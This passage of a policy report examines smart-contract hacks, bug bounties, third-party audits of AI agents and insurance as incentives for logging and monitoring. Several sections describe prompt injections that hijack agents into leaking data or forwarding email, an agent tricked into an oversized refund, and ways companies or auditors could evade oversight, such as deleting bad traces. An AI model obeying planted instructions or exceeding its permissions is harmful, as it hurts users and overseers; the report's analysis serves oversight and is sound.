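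Describing Euler as "audited" obscures important differences among its auditors. According to CryptoPotato, the flawed feature was outside the scope of every audit by one of them, Omniscia. Another, Sherlock, had reviewed the upgrade, and rekt.news reports that it took responsibility for missing the flaw. Euler was right to pay for a new review when its code changed, but that review failed, and the earlier audits couldn't help because the function didn't exist yet.

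The flaw then remained on a public blockchain for eight months, according to CryptoPotato. Anyone could have read the code and warned Euler, but the attacker was the first to act on the flaw. CertiK's *Euler Finance Incident Analysis* says the company's monitors flagged a suspicious flash loan, and BlockSec's *Euler Finance Incident* (2024) says that company's system also detected the attack. These alerts helped investigators explain what had happened but did not prevent the loss. The attacker returned most of the money after negotiations.

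### KelpDAO and the setting outside the audit

KelpDAO lost $292 million on April 18, 2026, without any flaw in its smart contracts. It issued the rsETH token and ran a bridge, a service that locks tokens on one blockchain and releases the same number on another. The bridge released tokens only after a verifier confirmed that someone had locked them elsewhere. The audit firm OpenZeppelin explains that LayerZero, which supplied the messaging system, recommended at least two independent verifiers. KelpDAO had kept the default of one.

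The attackers took control of two servers that supplied the verifier with blockchain data. They then flooded the other servers with traffic until the verifier relied entirely on the two they controlled. Those two servers falsely reported that someone had locked 116,500 rsETH. The verifier confirmed the report, and KelpDAO's contract released the tokens as its code specified.

A second, independent verifier would have made this attack fail. Auditors typically examine code, not the settings a company chooses when it connects to a supplier, so another ordinary audit would probably not have helped. OpenZeppelin recommends continuous reviews that include such settings. It also sells them, but the case for checking this setting doesn't depend on who makes it. After the theft, LayerZero announced that it would no longer sign messages for any application with a single verifier, which protects customers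 who would never have paid for a review.

Outsiders bore much of the damage. The attackers deposited most of the stolen tokens with Aave, a separate lending protocol, and borrowed about $190 million against them. Aave faced between $123 million and $230 million in bad debt, although its own contracts had also worked as designed. KelpDAO could have avoided this with a different setting, but it stood to bear only part of the loss.

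### What carries over to AI agents

An audit of an agent can have the same gaps in scope. Suppose an auditor approves the code of the online shop's refund agent. The shop then lets the agent issue refunds of up to $10,000 without human approval, instead of $100, or gives it access to every customer's address. The code hasn't changed, but the agent can now do much more damage. A useful audit report would have to name the model version, instructions, tools and permissions the auditor examined, and the shop would have to check whether they still match the agent it runs.

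Changes made after a review are probably a bigger problem for agents than for smart contracts. Euler's developers controlled the upgrade and could send it to an auditor. An agent's deployer may not learn in advance that its provider has changed the model, and its own employees may rewrite the agent's instructions every week. An annual audit would soon be out of date. The deployer would need to decide in advance which changes, such as adding a payment tool, require another review, because reviewing every change in wording would cost too much.

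The thefts also show that a record prevents little if nobody can act on it in time. A public blockchain permanently records every transaction for anyone to inspect, which is a more complete record of actions than almost any agent has. Attackers still stole billions of dollars. KelpDAO noticed the attack and blocked further activity within the hour, but the money was already gone. Preventing the loss would have required a check before the payment went out, as with the shop's duplicate refund.

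The KelpDAO attack shows why an agent's trace has to contain the data the agent received. The attackers' servers sent false data to the verifier and correct data to everyone else, including LayerZero's monitoring. In a similar attack on the shop's agent, a monitor that looked up the order record separately could miss the problem, because it would find the correct record while the agent had acted on a false one.

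Still, investigators could use the public ledger after the thefts to work out how the Euler attack happened, and researchers could use it to compare losses across thousands of protocols. Public databases of AI incidents can't yet support such work.

Smart contracts differ from agents in ways that limit the comparison. A smart contract always does the same thing given the same inputs and circumstances, so an auditor can test precise claims, such as whether users can ever withdraw more than they own. An agent's model may respond differently to two customers who ask for the same thing in different words, so a clean test result is weaker evidence about the next case. But a shop can switch off its agent or change its instructions as soon as it finds a fault, while developers usually can't change a smart contract after launch.

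Agent failures also cause different losses from smart-contract flaws. Anyone can attack a smart contract anonymously and keep the proceeds, so even a rare flaw can be very expensive. Many agent failures are accidents, with nobody looking for the worst possible mistake. Banks can sometimes reverse a wrongful payment, and victims can at least identify the shop that made it. But an address leaked by an agent may go unnoticed, whereas a stolen deposit shows up on the ledger, so an auditor that missed the leak might not lose even the few months of business that smart-contract auditors lose after a theft.

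Smart-contract auditors also have little reason to check whether a protocol keeps adequate records, because the blockchain keeps the main ones automatically. Their results are evidence of how well outside reviewers find flaws in code, but not direct evidence of whether an audit would make a company keep better traces or respond to its alerts.

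## Bug bounties

An audit ends when the auditor delivers the report, but attackers can keep testing the system for years. A company that also offers a bug bounty keeps other outsiders looking for flaws, and the bounty costs little if they find none.

### From offer to repair

The company first publishes which systems outsiders may test, which flaws count and what it pays at each level of severity. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, ideally with steps to reproduce it. Staff then triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, whether somebody has already reported it and how much harm it could do. If they accept the report, the company pays the finder, fixes the flaw and usually publishes the details afterwards.

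Most of the work goes into reports that earn nothing. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations, ran a bounty for more than six years. *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, by curl's founder (Stenberg, 2025), describes a team of seven that received three or four reports a week and usually replied within an hour. Assessing a report took from hours to several days. The team quickly dismissed most reports and moved ordinary bugs to a public list. Only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit.

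DeFi protocols use two kinds of bug bounty. Landsman and colleagues explain that Immunefi, the largest platform, hosts open-ended offers, while Code4rena runs contests of three to seven days in which an average of about 70 reviewers compete for a prize pool. Both pay far more for severe flaws than for minor ones, which encourages reviewers to look for the most dangerous flaws but gives them little reason to report the minor ones that a fixed-fee auditor is supposed to cover.

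### Pricing a report against a theft

A bug bounty has to cover the cost of failed searches as well as successful ones. If each search for a critical flaw takes $20,000 of work and one in 20 succeeds, even an honest researcher needs a reward of $400,000 to break even.

It may also have to compete with theft. Let *F* be the funds that a flaw exposes, *b* the share of those funds the protocol pays for a report, and *q* the chance that it accepts the report and pays. Let *g* be the share of the funds a thief can expect to keep, after allowing for failed attempts and the cost of hiding the money, and *P* the dollar value the finder puts on the risk of prison. A finder who cares only about money reports the flaw if

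*q* · *b* · *F* > *g* · *F* − *P*.

Suppose *g* is 20%, *P* is $3 million and the protocol always pays.

| Funds exposed | Expected gain from theft | Fixed reward | Reward of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | −$1 million | $100,000 | $1 million |
| $20 million | $1 million | $100,000 | $2 million |
| $200 million | $37 million | $100,000 | $20 million |

The fixed reward is no longer enough to deter theft once the flaw exposes more than $15.5 million. This is the main reason crypto programs often promise a share of the funds at risk. A protocol's deposits can grow tenfold in a few months, and the reward then grows with them. In this example, though, a 10% share is enough only up to $30 million, because the fear of prison doesn't grow with the size of the theft. If finders expect the protocol to dispute half of all valid reports, that limit drops to $20 million.

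Most researchers wouldn't steal at any price, so the formula applies only to the finder a protocol should worry about most. But the protocol may not want to pay what that finder requires. Suppose a flaw exposes $20 million, there is a 50% chance that a thief would otherwise find it first, and the protocol itself bears 10% of any loss. A report then saves the protocol an expected $1 million, less than the $2 million bounty it would owe under a 10% rule. The protocol and its depositors together, however, save an expected $10 million. A low loss share therefore holds down bounties as well as spending on monitoring.

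Some payouts have still been very large. Landsman and colleagues list $10 million for a flaw in the Wormhole bridge in 2022, the largest bounty on record, and $6 million for one in Aurora. Code4rena's highest earner had made about $1.3 million from contests, and the tenth-highest about $293,000. Immunefi had paid out more than $90 million by 2024.

The study also repeats a claim that Immunefi's bug finders prevented $25 billion in losses, more than three times the $7.6 billion reportedly lost to all smart-contract thefts by the end of 2023. The claim makes sense only as the total amount of money that the reported flaws put at risk, and thieves would probably never have found many of those flaws.

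Ordinary software companies pay much less. Google offered $500 to $7,500 for a product flaw in its most important open-source projects, and up to $31,337 for a flaw that would compromise their supply chain.

### Whether bounties prevented thefts

Landsman and colleagues find, across 99,818 protocol-months, that protocols with a bounty suffered fewer hacks and smaller losses over the following six months. The risk of a hack was 0.4 percentage points lower for protocols with a bounty than for similar protocols without one. Within the same protocol, the risk was 1.7 points lower in months with a bounty than in months without one. Chance alone is unlikely to explain either difference.

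Timing could explain much of the second finding. Nearly 80% of hacks happen within six months of launch, and teams usually add a bounty after launch, so a protocol's later months would look safer even if the bounty did nothing. The study's reported controls include the calendar year but not the protocol's age.

The study also finds that a hacked protocol becomes 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to adopt a bounty within six months, compared with a starting rate of about 10%. This can make bounties look more effective than they are. Suppose 100 protocols each suffer one hack, and 25 of them then start a bounty. Comparing those 25 before and after would show 25 hacks without a bounty and perhaps one or two with it, even if the bounty did nothing. There could also be a bias in the other direction, since a protocol may add a bounty when its deposits grow and it becomes a more attractive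 target.

To deal with such problems, the paper again uses ChatGPT's release as an instrument, which raises the same doubt about whether ChatGPT affected hacking directly. The estimated fall in risk is 27.9 percentage points, but only about 4% of protocols are hacked within six months of launch, so a typical protocol's risk cannot fall that far. The margin of error runs from about 2 to 54 points, and only the low end is believable.

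The finding on losses adds little because the study uses the logarithm of losses, which mostly reflects whether a theft happened at all. Fewer thefts would therefore produce most of the measured fall, even if each theft were as large as before.

It is still reasonable to think bounties help. Paying a researcher $10 million for the Wormhole flaw got it reported to the people who could fix it, and the value of that is clear without a statistical test. But the study cannot show how many thefts a typical bounty prevents.

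There is better evidence on when protocols adopt bounties. Among larger protocols, a hack multiplied the odds of starting a bounty by about 2.5 for clients of lesser-known auditors and about 1.6 for clients of the best-known ones. Only 4% of all protocols had a bounty before launch. Many teams evidently start paying for outside scrutiny only after a theft makes its value clear.

### What AI companies pay for

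A company that invites reports of flaws may still pay nothing for reports of an agent's failures. It may have only a disclosure program, which gives outsiders somewhere to send reports but need not pay for them. Even a bounty may cover only conventional security flaws, such as a flaw that exposes a password database. An agent that obeys a stranger's email may not qualify, because every component can be working as its programmers intended.

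OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for such cases. It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, as well as other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the finder can show plausible and material harm. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, are out of scope, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programs for particular dangers such as biological weapons. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500, for a report that describes a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommends a remedy.

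A prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify, which reduces the number of attempts needed to confirm a report. Five attempts give a 97% chance of reproducing an attack that works 50% of the time, whereas an attack that works 5% of the time needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance. But attackers don't need a reliable method. Someone who sends a planted instruction to 10,000 agents and succeeds with 5% of them has hijacked 500, yet a researcher who reported that attack would earn nothing under the rule.

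Google has a bounty program for AI products that covers security flaws and abuse under one set of rules. OffSeq's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems among the content issues that the program excludes. That label clearly fits a planted instruction that makes a chatbot say something offensive, but one that makes an agent forward a user's email does the kind of damage that security programs exist to prevent.

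These rewards are small compared with what a criminal could earn. A thief who used a hijacked shopping agent to take $200 from each of 500 users would get $100,000, more than 13 times OpenAI's top reward. The program therefore depends on researchers who wouldn't carry out the attack or sell it. A modest reward could be enough to get accidental failures reported, such as a refund agent that sometimes pays twice, because nobody else would pay to know about them. But outsiders can rarely find these failures, because they depend on the shop's own settings and order records.

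### The flood of AI-written reports

An open bounty attracts anyone whose expected reward exceeds the cost of writing a report. If a program pays $5,000 and a report takes $500 of work, submitting is worthwhile only if the report has at least a 10% chance of earning the bounty. If an AI system writes the report for $1, a chance of one in 5,000 is enough. The company still has to review every submission. If each review costs $400, the company spends $2,500 per valid report when 16% of reports are valid and $8,000 when 5% are.

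The curl team met this problem early, receiving more and more reports during 2025 that described functions and crashes that didn't exist. According to LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg tried a form that asked people to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

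In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would again accept reports through the bounty platform HackerOne from March 1, still without rewards. By April, reports of invented flaws had almost disappeared, but Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the overall rate of reports at about double that of 2025. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI assistance, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before the flood.

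Removing the money probably drove away some people who had been gambling on a payout. Better AI models must also have helped, since maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they saw the same improvement. Programs that still paid kept getting bad reports. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled in three weeks of March, and that most were false or low-quality. Google stopped accepting most new reports to its open-source bounty in October, though its AI bounty continued. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid.

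Good reports can overwhelm a team as well. The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July to give its maintainers a rest. In his weekly letter of October 24, 2026, Stenberg mentioned about 10 new reports a day, which would occupy five people full time if each report took four hours. Two days later, curl began asking people to post less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix.

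In November, the curl team received 45 vulnerability reports from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability, partly because the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as one. Telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs took people who knew how programmers actually use curl.

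### What cheaper bug-finding does to prices

Bounties used to pay for scarce human effort, and AI makes that effort much less scarce. If a search that cost $20,000 now takes $1,000 of computing and still has a one-in-20 chance of success, the reward needed to pay for it falls from $400,000 to $20,000. The reward may fall further for flaws that a company can find by running the same AI software itself.

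The reward needed to compete with theft doesn't fall, because stolen funds are worth as much as before. Rewards should therefore drop most for flaws that many people can find but few can profit from exploiting. Researchers also face more competition. If ten run similar tools and find the same flaw, only the first gets paid.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has changed its prices in roughly this way. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that from July 27 the public reward for a critical flaw fell from at least $20,000 to $10,000, while invited researchers could earn $30,000 or more. GitHub said it wanted to reduce noise, so the change is not clear evidence that finding flaws has become cheaper. It does give researchers a reason to protect a good record. The drawback is that an unknown researcher who finds a critical flaw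 now earns a third of what an invited one would.

Another response came from Google, which decided in March to require stronger proof for some rewards, such as a fix that the project's maintainers have already accepted (CSO Online, 2026). This returns some of the work to the person who found the flaw. It also pays for fixes, which have become scarce. Attackers can use the same tools as researchers, so a report protects users only if somebody fixes the flaw before an attacker finds it too. Thirteen days after OSS-Scanner's email, 11 of the problems it had found in curl were still unfixed.

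### Whether a bounty pays for better records

Nobody earns a bounty for telling the online shop that its traces omit the refund amount. A missing record doesn't let an attacker steal anything, and it would probably fail OpenAI's requirement of plausible and material harm. A researcher who tricked the agent into refunding $1,800 could be paid for the trick, but not for reporting that no alert went off.

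Companies do need records to handle some reports. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* directs complaints about harmful content to the in-product feedback button, because it captures the user's context and the model version, which staff need to diagnose the problem. The same applies to agents. If someone reports that a web page hijacked an agent, a full trace can show within minutes whether it happened and which step went wrong. Without one, an engineer has to recreate the page, the account and perhaps a model version that the provider has since replaced.

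Suppose traces cut the review of a report from four hours to one, and an engineer's hour costs $100. A company with 10 reports a day would save $3,000 a day, which is a good reason to keep detailed traces. But finders usually report within days or weeks, and often from test accounts. The company could get most of this benefit from traces it deletes after 30 days, and those wouldn't help a customer who discovers a leak after six months. OpenAI's rule weakens the incentive further, since a flaw that appears in half of all attempts is easy to confirm by retrying.

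A program could reward better monitoring directly by paying testers for missed alerts. The shop could give approved testers a set of dummy accounts and a list of forbidden outcomes, such as a refund above $100 without approval. A tester who caused one would earn $500 if staff failed to respond within an hour, and another $500 if staff couldn't explain from the trace how it happened. The list would have to be precise, or testers would submit too many borderline cases. Staff also must not be able to tell the dummy accounts from real ones. OpenAI's published categories include nothing like this.

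## Third-party audits of AI agents

An auditor with access to a company's systems can check whether the company keeps full traces and responds to its alerts, provided the audit covers both. Bounty hunters can't see either because they test the system from outside.

### What an auditor can examine

An auditor could check the online shop's rule on refunds above $100 in several ways. The written policy would show only that the rule exists. The payments system's settings would show whether the system is set to block refunds that no employee has approved. To find out whether the block works, the auditor could request a $180 refund from a dummy account. But to learn how often the agent broke the rule with real customers last spring, the auditor needs traces from that period.

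If a share *p* of refunds broke the rule, a random sample of *n* traces will include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of refunds broke the rule, an auditor who checks 300 traces has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.1% did, the auditor needs about 3,000 traces for the same chance. Software can search every trace for a missing approval, so sample size matters mostly for failures that a person has to judge, such as whether the agent understood a complaint.

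If a developer stores only token counts and error messages, the auditor has no traces to sample. Even a developer that claims to keep every trace may have gaps, so the auditor should compare the traces with a record that the agent's software doesn't produce. If the payments system shows 10,000 refunds and the developer has traces for only 9,400, the developer has to explain the other 600.

An audit that samples real traces requires the company to install instrumentation first. A customer who insists on such an audit therefore creates demand for logs without having to know what a good log contains. This effect is plausible, but the reasoning is based on how audits work, not on measurements of what companies did. An audit of policies and settings would create much less demand for logs, so the effect depends heavily on the standard the auditor applies.

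### What three standards require

Companies that sell agents commonly cite three standards. SOC 2, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs, covers a service company's general controls. According to the software vendor Fini, an independent auditor reports on whether the company's security controls worked over a stated period. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages its AI systems. AIUC-1, which the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, applies to a particular agent.

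| Standard | What the auditor examines | What it requires about records and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The company's general controls | Nothing specific to what an agent does |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management of AI | Event logs at least while the AI system is in use |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent | Logs of the agent's activity and tool calls, and alerts when it exceeds its limits |

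A company could have a clean SOC 2 report and excellent records of employee logins but no record of the refunds its agent issued. The ISO standard, as Aviso Consultancy quotes it, does require logs but sets no format for them, so two certified companies could keep very different records.

AIUC-1 is the most specific of the three. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to an international body of financial regulators in July 2026, reproduces the standard's text. Each requirement lists "shoulds" and usually "mays". For logging, the "shoulds" include recording inputs, processing steps and outputs, and storing them for an "appropriate" period. A separate requirement covers tracking all tool calls. But recording the parameters and results of those calls, recording human approvals and protecting logs against tampering are all "mays".

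The shop's agent might therefore meet the main logging requirements by recording that it called the refund tool, without recording how much it refunded or who approved the refund. AIUC's response to financial regulators advises banks with high-risk AI systems to rely on records of tool calls "with parameters and results", permissions and human approvals instead of the model's written reasoning. However, AIUC's own standard makes most of those records optional.

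A draft requirement from HITRUST, an organization that certifies information security, is stricter about content. It lists what a log must contain, which is the exact input to the model, the time, the user account, the origin of the request, the exact output and the model version. An auditor can easily check such a list. A log that met the requirement would still miss one of the failures in the refund example, in which the model proposed $180 and the scaffolding sent $1,800, because it would contain the model's correct output but not the faulty payment request.

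The evidence an auditor accepts matters as much as the wording. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, which reproduces an earlier release of AIUC-1, gives the typical evidence for logging as a screenshot of the code or settings, or some example log entries, once every 12 months. A screenshot shows only that logging was on that day, and the company can choose its best log entries. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation to perform these audits, describes a more demanding process in which the auditor reviews production code, settings and logs, but it sells the audits and so has a reason to stress their rigor. Even a review of logs reveals little about typical runs unless the auditor picks the sample.

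### Who runs AIUC-1 and who profits

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. FinTech Global's *AI underwriting firm AIUC raises $15m to boost adoption* (2025) lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among AIUC's early investors. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC begins an assessment by finding gaps in the client's controls and helping to fix them, and the assessment typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC therefore tests and certifies agents that it helped to prepare.

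The auditors collect evidence on the controls and write the reports. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the vendor chooses both its auditor and the agent to certify. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI also advertises the service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. More competition should lower prices, but auditors can also compete by being less thorough.

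Zeltser compares AIUC's position to that of the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders respond that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if they certified a bad agent.

Credit-rating agencies had no comparable incentive, but this one applies only to harm that leads to a claim. Suppose a certified agent causes $60,000 of harm a year, mostly by leaking strangers' addresses, and victims successfully claim only $9,000. An insurer that charges $12,000 for the policy makes money on that agent and has no financial reason to refuse the certificate.

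In its response to the regulators, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create false confidence across many companies at once.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a large experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors and could revoke their certification for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

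*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the plants studied paid about $480 on average for an audit. A proper audit of a typical plant cost an estimated $800, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones for two years. The new rules had four parts:

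- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

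Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the other plants, without telling the auditors, to measure how honestly auditors reported under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

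The new rules reduced false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the change.

The plants also polluted less under the new rules. When engineers measured pollution at 408 of them about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues suggest that these plants had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants.

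The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, since doing the work properly cost the average auditor about $520 more and the new fee was only $420 higher. About 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, which could have biased the comparison, but adjusting for this only reduced the estimated fall in false reports from 23 percentage points to 19.

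### Applying the Gujarat rules to agents

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $5,000 a year on the shop's audit and would keep the shop as a client for another five years if it passes. An honest failing report would then cost the auditor $25,000. If an overseer back-checks one report in five, always detects a false one and revokes the auditor's accreditation, honesty is more profitable only if that accreditation is worth more than $125,000. A large firm's accreditation is easily worth that much, but a small firm's may not be. Random assignment removes this incentive to be lenient, because leniency can't help the auditor keep the client. Reputation is a weaker safeguard, judging by smart-contract auditors, who lost business for only a few months after missing a flaw.

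Back-checks would be harder for agents than for factories because the company's own software writes an agent's trace, whereas the engineers in Gujarat took their own samples from chimneys and waste pipes. A second auditor who reread the same traces could catch a careless first auditor but not a company that had deleted the worst runs. The back-check would need outside evidence, such as bank records or refund requests that the shop doesn't know are tests.

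The Gujarat plants also had to submit audits, and the regulator could shut them down. A vendor that fails a voluntary audit of its agent can go without the certificate or try another auditor. Honest reports would therefore change vendors' behavior less than they changed the plants', unless customers refused to buy uncertified agents.

### Four levels of assurance for leading AI companies

Even a perfect audit of the shop's agent would leave out the model inside it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed regular audits of the companies that build the most advanced models (those less than a year behind the best available). Auditors would use confidential information to check the companies' safety and security claims. The proposal doesn't cover businesses that only deploy other companies' models, but they say an audit of such a business is fully credible only if someone has also audited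 the underlying model.

The proposal has four levels of assurance, each requiring more access and more records than the one below.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, some internal documents | Differences between the documents and actual practice |
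| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs, any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all systems, surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

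At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word and test the model. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Only the top two levels are designed to catch a company that tries to deceive its auditors.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all companies in this group and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced. They stress that an auditor can assess one component correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, a company might submit its safest product while running a riskier one internally, or connect a model that is safe on its own to tools that make it dangerous.

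Only part of this plan was in use when the paper appeared. AI companies had already taken part in a few assessments at about level 1, and British and American government institutes had found problems that developers fixed before release. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a way for auditors to examine a model without either side exposing its secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The paper predicted that level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026, level 3 possibly by early 2027 and level 4 possibly by late 2027, though levels 3 and 4 would require large investments. It was predicting when auditors could do this work, not when companies would agree to it. Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI systems, including AIUC, and would benefit if the plan succeeded.

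### Certificates for agents that change every week

Suppose the shop changes its agent every week after an audit, and each change has a 2% chance of breaking something the auditor approved. The chance that everything still works is 77% after three months, 59% after six months and 35% after a year.

AIUC-1 partly addresses this by requiring outside tests at least every three months between annual audits. If those tests found every fault and the shop fixed them all, the chance would never fall below 77%. But the quarterly tests cover the agent's behavior, such as whether it makes unauthorized tool calls. In the earlier release that myctrl.tools reproduces, auditors check logging only once a year. If an update in February stops the shop's software from recording refund amounts, the next audit may not reveal it until December.

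Brundage and colleagues recommend checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as who is responsible for safety, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor settings and behavior. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer held.

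In its response to the regulators, AIUC says that changes such as a new model version, new tools, higher transaction limits or modified logging should trigger a new review of the affected parts.

Much of this could be automated for the refund agent. Every night, a program could compare the model version, instructions, tools and permissions with those the auditor approved. It could also request a refund from a dummy account and confirm that the trace contains the amount and the approval. It would detect the February fault within a day. The results should go directly to the auditor, since a shop that received them first could hide a failure. The nightly program can't replace the annual audit, because it detects only the problems somebody has programmed it to look for.

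### What audits cost small developers

An audit costs a developer with five customers nearly as much as it costs one with 5,000. In the earlier example of two agents that look alike, the vendor that kept full traces earned $9,000 a year from each customer if buyers could recognize its quality, and lost $1,000 if they couldn't. If a certificate costs $30,000 a year and convinces buyers, the vendor needs at least four customers to cover the cost. Adding quarterly tests at $10,000 each raises the minimum to eight.

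But if the vendor with poor records can pass the same audit by submitting a screenshot of its logging settings, buyers learn nothing about the traces, and the better vendor has wasted $30,000. A cheap, lenient audit can therefore be a worse deal for a small developer than an expensive, strict one.

Audits would cost less if one audit of the developer served all its customers and each shop paid only for a short check of its own permissions and refund limits. The shop would still need that check because the developer's certificate doesn't show that the shop has set up its agent safely.

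### Private auditors with government recognition

Governments could also supervise private auditors instead of auditing AI companies themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit companies listed on US stock markets and can investigate and fine those auditors.

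AIUC accredits AIUC-1's auditors itself, so they have no comparable overseer. In July 2026, Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues were still recommending that industry bodies create accreditation programs and that governments recognize effective private standards in official guidance or purchasing rules. Government recognition would make certificates more valuable and probably increase demand for audits.

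Requiring audits would not by itself make them honest. Gujarat had government-certified auditors, mandatory audits and severe penalties on paper, but its auditors still falsified more than a quarter of their readings. Brundage and colleagues would require companies to disclose their financial ties to auditors and would limit how freely they can shop for a favorable one. But their plan requires an independent source to pay auditors only from level 3 upward, so companies could still pay their own auditors at the two lower levels, which are the ones recommended for the near future.

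## Insurance

An insurer that covers an agent pays for some of the harm the agent causes, while an auditor collects its fee whether or not harm occurs. In return for a yearly premium, the insurer promises to cover certain losses up to a limit, usually after the policyholder has paid a deductible. Because the insurer bears these losses, it has a reason to ask for good records, and it can refuse cover or charge more to companies that don't keep them. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company whose losses are insured has less reason to prevent them.

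### How the premium changes spending on monitoring

In the spending model, an agent without monitoring has an expected loss of $200,000 a year, and a company that bears the whole loss does best by spending $50,000 to halve it. Suppose an insurer covers the whole loss and, for simplicity, charges nothing for its own costs.

| Premium | Company spends on monitoring | Premium or expected loss it pays | Total cost to the company |
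|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Flat $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Equal to the expected loss | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| $200,000, with 25% off for the $50,000 program | $0 or $50,000 | $200,000 or $150,000 | $200,000 either way |
| $200,000, with 40% off for the same program | $50,000 | $120,000 | $170,000 |

Under the flat premium, monitoring costs the company $50,000 and saves it nothing, because only the insurer's losses fall. If the premium tracks risk, the company again has a reason to spend the full $50,000. A 25% discount only covers the cost of the program, so the company has no reason to run it.

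The two discounts in the table come from real markets. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% to customers with excellent security, such as reliable backups and login codes in addition to passwords. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Both figures are maximums, so a typical customer probably saves less.

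An insurer could also lower the premium gradually as monitoring improves, up to the same maximum discount. With a 25% cap, the company in the example would stop spending at about $16,700, which is enough to cut the expected loss by a quarter. With a 40% cap, it would spend about $33,300. The nuclear discount is therefore a much stronger incentive, but the saving also depends on the size of the premium. A shop that pays $3,000 a year for cover can save at most $750 with a 25% discount, which wouldn't pay an engineer to connect its agent to an alerting system.

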